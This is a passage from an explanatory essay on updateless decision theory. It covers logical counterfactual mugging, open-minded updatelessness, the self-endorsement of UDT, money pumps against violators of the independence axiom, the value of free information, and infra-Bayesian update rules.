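The choice of prior becomes harder when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Maya picks a large number at random, and Omega uses the digit of pi at that position instead of tossing a coin. Omega tells her that the digit is odd and asks for $100. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay when told the digit was odd. Before anyone worked out the digit, she would have given each result a probability of one-half and preferred a policy of paying. An agent that still acts on that policy after learning the digit is called logically updateless.

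A coin might have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been even, so there is no possible world in which Maya wins. If she cares only about possible worlds, caring about other branches no longer gives her a reason to pay. She may still have a reason if she thinks that Omega might have bet on odd instead of even, or that Omega is running a copy of her and lying to it about the digit.

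The forecast is also harder to define for a digit of pi than for a coin toss. To find out what Maya would do after a different toss, Omega could tell a copy of her that the coin had landed the other way. But a copy told something false about pi might calculate the digit and discover that the claim was false. Omega could tamper with the copy's calculation, but Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, sees no principled way to decide which part of the copy's thinking to change.

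*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a partial solution. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses those early probabilities to choose a policy for how to use whatever the inductor computes later. If the agent chooses its policy after a minute and the digit takes an hour to compute, the agent pays, because paying looked better while it was still uncertain about the digit.

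If the digit takes only ten seconds to compute, the same agent refuses. It could choose its policy after five seconds instead, but then it would be choosing how to act in every other situation after only five seconds' thought. The post acknowledges this trade-off, in which an agent that pays for easier digits has to "accept crazier possibilities". It offers no principled way to decide when the agent should choose its policy, and it calls the whole method a "dirty trick".

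Committing at the first opportunity has the same limit. Maya has known since school that pi begins 3.14. If Omega offered her the prize only if the second decimal digit of pi were odd, she would have to reason as she would have before learning that it was 4. Few people would think a commitment made on January 1 should cover that case.

### How much of the past to keep

Starting from a very early prior is dangerous even without Omega. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that an agent updateless about logic may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Experience may correct a bad prior if the agent updates, but an updateless agent can respond to experience only in the ways that the bad prior recommends.

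How much this matters depends on the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a mugging with a biased coin. The agent initially considers every bias equally likely, and Omega lets her watch several practice tosses. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands on the losing side, and may pay $100 if it lands on the winning side.

In one version, Omega asks only what she would do after the practice tosses she actually saw. In that case, she should use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and agree to pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11. At exactly 10/11, the expected loss of 10/11 × $10 equals the expected gain of 1/11 × $100.

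In another version, Omega gives her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall probability of paying, taken across all the practice tosses she might have seen. Her best policy is then to pay regardless of what she sees. Even if almost all the practice tosses land on the losing side, paying after that evidence raises her chance of the prize in every case where the final toss goes her way. If the evidence has probability p, paying after it adds $50p to her expected winnings, because half of all final tosses are winners, and its expected cost is at most $10p.

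So an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on the practice tosses when Omega's forecast takes them into account, and ignores them otherwise. As in the urn and envelope cases, this depends on whether the agent's choice in one branch affects the others.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, because an agent's beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to think. But they don't yet know how to make it do so. An observation such as "the coin landed tails" is a definite event, whereas an agent that thinks for longer changes many of its beliefs at once, and it is unclear what to count as its observation.

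Soto, the critic to whom Yudkowsky addressed his remarks about learning, argued in 2024 that no rule can tell every agent, whatever its prior, when to let its actions depend on information. Learning the digit of pi helps Maya if a quiz show asks for it, but hurts her, by her earlier standard, if it makes her refuse Omega. If she knew only these two situations could arise, she could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and forgetting it afterward. But in general, she can't foresee every use of a piece of information.

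Soto argues that an agent who learns everything and then decides what to use faces the same problem when she makes that decision. If her way of deciding depends on all she has learned, a rival can influence her through what she learns. If it doesn't, she is being updateless about that information, and her prior already determines how she will act.

One commenter proposed that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and they would still pay Omega when it uses an ordinary coin. They would refuse to pay when it uses the digit of pi, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubted that one can always separate calculations from observations, and he worried that other agents might gain an advantage by not updating on calculations. The proposal is still attractive to anyone who doesn't expect to meet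 many agents of that kind.

### Thinking of something new

Soto's worry is most serious when agents race to commit. If Maya thinks too long about what a rival will do, she may learn something that makes her back down, so she may want to commit before she has thought much. She could then commit without having considered some important possibility.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose how an open-minded agent should respond when she thinks of a new possibility. She works out what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of it, and then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what she has already done. She does not conditionalize, because her old prior gave the new possibility no probability.

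Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose Maya gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. The other driver predicts her policy and moves first. If he foresees that she will keep going whatever he does, he swerves. So her best policy is to keep going, even if she sees him keep going.

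Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she decides she should have given crazy drivers a probability of *p*, a policy of always keeping going is worth −10*p*, because she crashes into them. A policy of swerving when the other driver keeps going is worth −1. She should swerve if *p* is above 1/10. If she thinks normal and crazy drivers deserved equal probability, the values are −5 and −1, so she swerves.

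But a normal driver who foresees this can exploit Maya. He keeps going so that she will think of crazy drivers and swerve, which leaves her with −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever changing it would let others exploit the agent. That version protects Maya from the normal driver but makes her crash into a crazy one. They show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and also be safe from such exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, which seems right here, since Maya now considers a crash with a crazy driver a serious risk.

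LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the idea more broadly as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence. Demski published a defense of the idea in August 2024. Soto thinks it helps identify which partial commitments look good to us now, but doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and commitment. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of the revised prior to a further theory.

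The proposal makes updatelessness more sensible, but also moves it further from the idea of sticking to what an earlier self decided. When Maya swerves, she is following a policy she never adopted, supported by a prior she never held. Resolute choice handles her case more simply, because dynamic consistency in Lotito's sense makes an exception for new information. A resolute Maya can make a new plan when she learns that crazy drivers exist.

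### Rules that endorse themselves

An updateless agent may have the advantage of not needing anyone to have adopted its policy in advance. Demski and colleagues set out conditions under which updateless theory is self-endorsing, though they call their results mathematical sketches.

In this model, an agent's policy assigns an act to each observation. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they fix what the agent will do after other observations. Any policy that includes such acts has the same outward behavior as some plain policy without them.

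An agent using UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. This result assumes only fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behavior. A fair environment may penalize an agent for walking east, but not for being written in a particular programming language. A self-modifying policy is therefore worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behavior without self-modification.

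Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, and the agent never has to trust itself at other times. They want a result for agents that do not know in advance exactly what they will later decide. UDT 1.0, which chooses one output at a time, is closer to what they want, but it can get stuck with a worse combination of outputs. The agent that asks for $10 instead of $20, because it thinks it would have asked for $10 after the other toss, has a good reason to rewrite itself.

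They first rule out such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it also looks at least as good as what the agent actually does. With fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. But they concede that the agent then trusts its decisions because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that they are good. Their main result for UDT 1.0 uses five other assumptions:

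- Each self-modifying act changes what the agent does after exactly one other observation, and cannot force further self-modification.
- Such an act is worth as much as an outwardly identical act would be if the agent were going to make the changed choice anyway.
- When the agent considers two choices together, it expects to do at least as well by leaving one of them to its later reasoning as by fixing the best pair now.
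- The agent is certain that the choice that looks best after one observation also belongs to the best pair of choices.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The assumption about leaving a choice to later reasoning is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must also be able to reason about its own expectations, which is hard to do consistently.

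These results give updateless theory an advantage over causal decision theory, which recommends switching to another rule before a Newcomb problem. But in these results the agent evaluates every change by its own prior. An agent with an absurd prior would also endorse itself, so we can't use self-endorsement to choose a prior.

Even in problems without a predictor, a sophisticated chooser can prefer to stop being one. Before the draw in the Allais problem, sophisticated Rhoda would pay someone to hold her to the safe plan, so she would certainly accept a free chance to become resolute.

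It is less clear whether resolute choice endorses itself, and Kollin has said that the answer may depend on how one interprets resolute choice. Rhoda has no reason to change once she has planned to take the million. But suppose someone offers resolute Maya a free chance today to become updateless. If she might meet Omega without warning, she should accept, because otherwise she would have no plan to follow and would refuse to pay. She could decline if she had already made a general plan to act as she would have wanted today, but that plan is the commitment that turns an ordinary theory into its "son".

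The offer could also come later, when she is at the pub and has finished her one drink. If resoluteness means that her preferences now follow her plan, she wants to go home and has no reason to accept. If it means that she leaves although she would rather stay, she would accept a free chance to stop being resolute and would order another drink.

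## Money pumps, the independence axiom and free information

The main arguments against Rhoda and others who violate the independence axiom assume that they rank their options afresh at each point in a decision tree. Updateless agents don't do that, and much of what protects a resolute Rhoda from these arguments should therefore protect an updateless one too.

### The step that needs a fresh ranking

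Hammond's 1988 theorem concerns an agent who might face any finite decision tree in which every chance event has a positive probability. The theorem assumes that she judges acts only by their consequences and treats a given problem the same way whether it stands alone or forms the last part of a larger tree. Hammond proved that her choices then fit a coherent ranking that satisfies independence. If her ranking also has no sudden jumps as probabilities change, she must rank by expected utility at each point where she has learned something. Showing that she uses the same utility function at all these points requires further assumptions.

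The argument for independence compares two decision trees for an agent who prefers gamble A to gamble B. In the first, a chance event with probability *p* leads to a choice between A and B, and otherwise she gets C. If she reaches that choice, she treats it as a problem on its own, so she takes A. In the second, she chooses at the outset between two mixtures. Both give her C if the event doesn't happen, but if it does, one gives her A and the other gives her B. The two trees offer the same prospects, so if only consequences matter, she must choose the mixture with A, as independence requires.

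An agent can block this argument by taking C into account when she chooses between A and B. A resolute agent follows a plan she chose with C in mind, and an updateless agent still gives C its original weight.

Money pumps rely on the same step. Suppose Rhoda owns a ticket that gives her the gamble from the Allais problem if an 11% chance comes up, and $1 million if it doesn't. As before, the ticket is worth 0.9901 to her. A trader offers to replace the gamble with a sure million for a fee that lowers her utility by 0.005. The new ticket is worth 0.995 after the fee, so naive Rhoda agrees. If the 11% chance comes up, the trader offers to give her the gamble back for another 0.005. She now values the gamble at about 1.65 and the sure million at 1, so she agrees again and ends up with the gamble she started with, minus two fees. If the 11% chance doesn't come up, she has her million but has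 paid one fee for nothing. Either way, she would have done better to refuse both offers.

Foresight is not enough to prevent such losses. Gustafsson's money pump for violators of independence assumes that the agent works backward from her later choices. Sophisticated Rhoda suffers a loss of this kind when she pays a fee to be held to the safe plan, since she could have had the same million for free.

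Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* identifies another gap in these arguments. They place the same outcome at several points in a tree, which may be impossible if an outcome's description must include everything the agent cares about. Mom, for example, cares how Abigail came to get the gift. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent who cares only about money. If a rule makes that agent lose money she could have kept, we can reject it as a general rule. But this repair doesn't answer McClennen or Dai, because an agent who cares only about money can also avoid the loss by following a whole plan.

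### Why a whole plan prevents a sure loss

Suppose an agent faces a finite decision tree and knows every offer in it. A state specifies the outcome of every chance event. One plan dominates another if it gives a better result in every state.

At least one plan must be undominated. To find one, she can start with any plan and switch whenever another plan dominates it. Each switch improves her result in every state, so she never returns to a plan she has left. There are finitely many plans, so she eventually stops at one that no other plan dominates.

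Now suppose she chooses an undominated plan and carries it out. One available plan was to refuse every offer. If her chosen plan left her worse off in every state than refusing, refusing would dominate it. Since her plan is undominated, she can't suffer that loss.

This proof does not use independence. Rhoda's favorite plan is always undominated, because a plan that does better in every state also has a higher risk-weighted value. Against the trader, she compares keeping her original ticket (worth 0.9901), making only the first trade (0.995), and making both trades (about 0.985). If she is resolute, she makes the first trade and refuses the second.

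The proof also covers agents who judge plans by their worst case. The LessWrong post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* claims that preferring known probabilities to unknown ones does not by itself let anyone money-pump an agent. The claim is right if she carries out a whole plan, but she may lose money if she re-ranks her options after each observation.

The proof holds whether the agent remembers her plan or works it out again, as long as she carries out the same one. But an updateless agent who recomputes her policy may switch to a different one if two policies are tied for best. Suppose Maya can buy a coupon for $1 and then exchange it for $1. She could have a policy of buying the coupon and exchanging it, or of not buying it and keeping any coupon she somehow has. Both policies cost her nothing overall. If she picks the first policy when deciding whether to buy and the second when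 deciding whether to exchange, she buys the coupon, keeps it, and loses $1 for certain. As with Eve's apple, she can avoid this by remembering a plan or by always breaking ties the same way.

### Surprises and predictors

The guarantee applies only to offers that the agent foresaw. Suppose Rhoda expects the trader's first offer but not the second. She makes the first trade as planned. Then the 11% chance comes up and the trader offers her the gamble. If she treats this offer as a new problem, she accepts and suffers the sure loss. If she asks what she would have planned had she foreseen the offer, she compares 0.995 with 0.985 and refuses.

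An updateless agent with Rhoda's attitude to risk would reason in the second way regardless, but a resolute agent would do so only if she had a general plan to follow whatever plan she would have made.

This way of reasoning protects her from a single surprise offer, because she accepts the offer only if she ranks the revised plan at least as high as her old one, which she already ranked at least as high as refusing everything. It is less reliable if there is a different surprise offer on each branch, because she judges each offer as if the others did not exist. If she violates independence, she may accept offers that each improve her plan but together make it worse.

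Predictors cause a different problem, because the proof works only if the states don't vary with the plan. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the states are defined by whether the million is in the box, taking both boxes dominates taking one. But people who plan to take one box usually end up richer.

A causal reasoner can be guaranteed to lose money even when she resolutely carries out a plan that she considers undominated. This example adapts a case devised by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. An infallible predictor sells two sealed boxes for $1 each, and Maya may buy at most one. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, so at least one box contains $3. If she treats the contents as fixed, she must think at least one box has an even chance or better of containing $3, and therefore values it at $1.50 or more. She plans to buy that box, does so, and loses her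 $1 because it is empty.

An agent running Dai's algorithm keeps its dollar because it supposes that the contents depend on its policy. The proof works for this agent if a state includes only things that don't depend on the policy, such as how a coin lands. An agent therefore needs a suitable supposition rule as well as a whole plan to be protected from a sure loss.

### Updateless agents who violate independence

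In the 2009 post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, Dai asks when an agent should conditionalize. The literature on axioms gives a partial answer. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating from one set of axioms. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, explain that such results combine dynamic consistency, a form of separability, and the assumption that only a plan's final outcomes matter. An updateless agent rejects separability, so these results don't require her to maximize expected utility.

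In another 2009 post, Dai noticed that the independence axiom seems not to make sense when an agent is uncertain about where she is. The axiom is plausible for uncertainty about which world is actual, since what happens in one possible world shouldn't affect what she prefers in another. But suppose a machine copies Maya in her sleep, and both Mayas wake in identical rooms with three buttons. The first button gives vaccine A and the second gives vaccine B. The third gives A to the original and B to the copy. Only one vaccine works, they don't know which, and they want at least one Maya to be immune.

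Both Mayas reason alike, so if they press the first or second button, there is an even chance that neither will be immune. If they press the third, one of them certainly will be. But from each Maya's viewpoint, the third button offers only an even chance of A or B, and she is indifferent between the two. She prefers the third button anyway, just as Mom preferred a coin toss to giving either child the gift outright. An expected utility theorist can again include what both Mayas receive in each outcome, but then, as Dai pointed out, the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision.

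A commenter replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Maya gives up $100 after tails to gain $10,000 after heads. Dai wondered whether all sufficiently reflective agents should therefore adopt a single compromise between their preferences, and noted that the compromise might not take the form of expected utility.

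The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has made the argument more directly. He says that every argument he knows for expected utility assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the worlds where she would have observed something else. He thinks that self-endorsing agents would keep caring about those worlds. If so, the usual arguments for independence give them no reason to accept it.

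Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept. Garrabrant's rule ranks options by the geometric mean of the spouses' expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as multiplying them. The following utilities fit his example.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
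|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 | 10 |

If California is impossible, Boston scores 5 × 5 = 25 and Atlanta scores 8 × 1 = 8, so Alice and Bob choose Boston. If Bob might still get the California job, a plan to fall back on Boston gives Alice 5 and Bob 9, for a score of 45. A plan to fall back on Atlanta gives Alice 5.6 and Bob 8.2, for a score of 45.92, so they plan to go to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their ranking.

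If the offer falls through and they decide afresh, they will prefer Boston and pay to switch. An updateless couple won't, because they still give weight to the good luck Bob might have had. Garrabrant adds that they could reason this way even if they had never discussed the possibility of losing the job, which goes beyond resolute choice on most readings.

Paying Omega does not itself violate independence. Maya would rather keep $100 than lose it, and this ranking seems to reverse when we add the heads branch. But independence forbids such a reversal only when we add the same gamble to both options, and here the heads branch gives her $10,000 if her policy is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse. Paying does violate separability, but an agent can do so and still maximize expected utility over policies.

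An updateless agent could also use Rhoda's rule. Suppose Omega's prize is *Z* dollars and utility equals money. The worst result of a policy of paying is a loss of $100. The other possible result is better by *Z* + $100 and has a probability of one-half, which Rhoda's function *r*(*p*) = *p*² turns into a weight of one-quarter. The policy is therefore worth

REU(pay) = −100 + ¼ × (*Z* + 100) = *Z*/4 − 75

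Refusing is worth nothing, so she pays only if the prize exceeds $300. An updateless agent who maximizes expected utility pays if it exceeds $100. If the prize is $250, paying is worth $75 to the expected utility maximizer and −$12.50 to Rhoda, so at this prize they act differently after tails, although both judge their policies from before the toss. Resolute Rhoda has the same $300 threshold if she hears about the game before the toss.

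Refusing $250 doesn't prove that an agent violates independence, because someone who maximizes expected utility may also be cautious. For example, an agent with $150 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth has the same $300 threshold. With $1,000, her threshold would be about $111. To detect a violation, we would need to see her choices in several problems, as in the Allais case.

Garrabrant's argument removes one reason for accepting independence, but it doesn't show that the axiom is false. Someone might still find the axiom plausible as a rule for ranking whole gambles, whatever happens in decision trees. A commenter on his argument observed that an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decision to be consistent with. That explains why arguments from consistency have little force against such an agent, but it also leaves the agent with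 little guidance on how to rank policies.

### When free information is worth having

Maya's envelopes show why information is normally useful. She averages $5.50 if she sees the coin before choosing and $4.50 if she doesn't, so she should be willing to pay up to $1 to see it.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for an agent who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes. The proof assumes that she learns which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, that observing it doesn't change anything that affects her payoffs, and that she keeps all her earlier options and can choose differently after different observations. Since she can always ignore what she learns, her best act after each observation is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without it.

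Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this can fail for agents who violate independence. If Rhoda must choose between the sure million and the gamble before learning whether the 11% chance has come up, she chooses the million, and her prospect is worth 1. If someone tells her first, she will take the gamble when she can, and her prospect is worth only 0.9901. She would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 to avoid being told, which is also the most she would pay someone to hold her to the safe plan.

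If Rhoda chooses a whole plan and carries it out, free information can't make her worse off. For every act she could have chosen without the information, she can now plan to do that act whatever she learns, with the same prospects as before. She also gains plans that respond to the information, so her best plan must be at least as good as her best uninformed act. This holds for resolute and updateless agents alike, and for any way of ranking gambles that doesn't change when more options become available. In Rhoda's case, the news becomes worthless instead of harmful, because she takes the million either way.

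The argument fails if someone else reacts to her getting the information. For example, a predictor might charge $10 to anyone who has looked at a coin. A plan to ignore the coin would then be worth $10 less than not looking, so the new set of plans would no longer include her old options.

Information can also be harmful when other people receive it. Galanis (2019) shows that public information has "weakly negative value" when people share risks and the total to be shared is certain. For example, Maya and Omar know that one of their farms will earn $100 this year and the other will earn nothing, with equal chances. They can agree in advance to split the money and get $50 each. But if a public forecast reveals the lucky farm before they agree, its owner may see no reason to share. Without an agreement, each faces an even chance of $100 or nothing before the forecast, which is worse than a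 certain $50 for anyone who dislikes risk. Maya can't avoid this by ignoring the forecast, because Omar has heard it too.

If Omar and Maya are both updateless and can predict each other's policies well enough, the lucky one will still share. Omar plays the role of Omega, since he would share after good luck only if he expected Maya to do the same. Two resolute agents would share only if they had planned to before the forecast.

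### Updating in a way that supports the plan

Rhoda's plan can conflict with her later ranking because of the way she updates. We could give an agent an update rule under which her original plan still looks best after she learns something. Economists have studied this mainly for agents who consider a set of priors and judge each option by its worst case. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) explains that no update rule for such agents can always satisfy both separability and dynamic consistency. That paper's rule keeps separability, while under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule the plan that was best beforehand stays optimal after updating.

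Hanany and Klibanoff use an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the others are red or yellow. The agent thinks there could be anywhere from 30 to 50 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on black or red, and wins $1 if she is right. In one version she gets nothing if the ball is yellow, and in the other she gets $1. The table gives the worst-case value of each bet.

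| | Yellow pays nothing | Yellow pays $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, judged in advance | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Red, judged in advance | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Black, after updating every prior | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Red, after updating every prior | 0.43 | 0.43 |

She plans to bet on black in the first version and on red in the second. But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule, black looks slightly better in both versions, so she abandons her plan in the second.

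Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, she updates only some of her priors. These must include at least one under which the planned bet is still the best available, and may include others that rate that bet at least as highly. When yellow pays $1, she can keep the priors with at least 40 red balls. The worst case is then 1/2 for red and 4/9 for black, so she still wants to bet on red. When yellow pays nothing, she can keep the priors with at most 40 red balls, and she still wants to bet on black.

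Oddly, the rule can make her beliefs about the urn depend on which options she has. Suppose she can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 of a dollar if the ball is black or red, and leaves the payoff for yellow unchanged. Her best plan stays the same. But to prefer black to the hedge in the first version, she must now give black a probability of at least 19/36, and to prefer red to the hedge in the second, at most 17/36. She learns the same thing about the urn in both versions, but no single set of updated probabilities supports both plans.

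Hanany and Klibanoff prove that rules of their kind must depend on the available options in this way. The rules may also depend on which plan the agent chose, but they don't have to. They protect only the best plan, and no such rule can also preserve the agent's ranking of all the other plans.

They describe their approach as in the spirit of McClennen and Machina. It fits McClennen's view that a resolute agent prefers to carry out her plan when the time comes, so she needs no willpower to do it. A critic could object that she has chosen her beliefs to suit her plan.

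Infra-Bayesianism offers another way to keep the plan optimal. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, this framework for studying learning and intelligence developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explain its update rule with an agent who sees a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails". She is in one of two environments, to which she assigns no probabilities:

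- In Copy, she gets 1 if she names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, she gets 0.5 after tails whatever she says. After heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails helps her in Copy and doesn't hurt her in Reverse Heads, so her best plan includes it. If the coin lands heads and she considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0.

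The infra-Bayesian agent also remembers how much the tails branch contributed to her expected reward. It contributed 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If she says "heads" now, her total expected reward is 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so her worst case is 0.25. If she says "tails", her total is 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so her worst case is 0.5. She therefore says "tails", as she would have planned.

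This is close to what Machina's agent does with risks she has already borne. A 1993 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler contains an equivalent update rule. Under this rule, the agent in the urn example adds what she would have received from a yellow ball, so her values return to those in the top half of the table. She keeps all her priors and doesn't need to know whether a hedge is available, but she needs to know her payoffs on the other branches, which may depend on what she would have done there. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result does not apply to this rule, because the rule does more than replace one set of probabilities with another.

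The infra-Bayesian approach can also handle predictors, which Hanany and Klibanoff do not consider. In Diffractor and Vanessa's "Nirvana trick", each possible environment contains a fixed prediction, and the agent receives an infinite reward if her action contradicts it. Since she plans for the worst case, she ignores environments that would give her this reward and considers only those where the prediction is right.

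In counterfactual mugging, one environment contains a forecast that Maya will pay and another contains a forecast that she will refuse. Her worst case is the first environment if she pays, worth $4,950, and the second if she refuses, worth nothing. After tails, she still counts the $5,000 that the heads branch contributed in the first environment, so she pays. The trick lets an agent update on the coin and still follow the updateless policy, though Diffractor and Vanessa note that it needs some repairs before it works in general.

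A reader of their work asked why the earlier self is right to prefer "tails" if the later self, having seen heads, is indifferent. The reply was that the same question applies to ordinary conditionalization. If the earlier self could make later selves act as she thought best, conditionalization would be the right rule for an ordinary Bayesian and the new rule would be right for an infra-Bayesian. One concession in the reply was that an earlier self may have reason to trust her later self's judgment over her own, for example after the later self has done more calculation.
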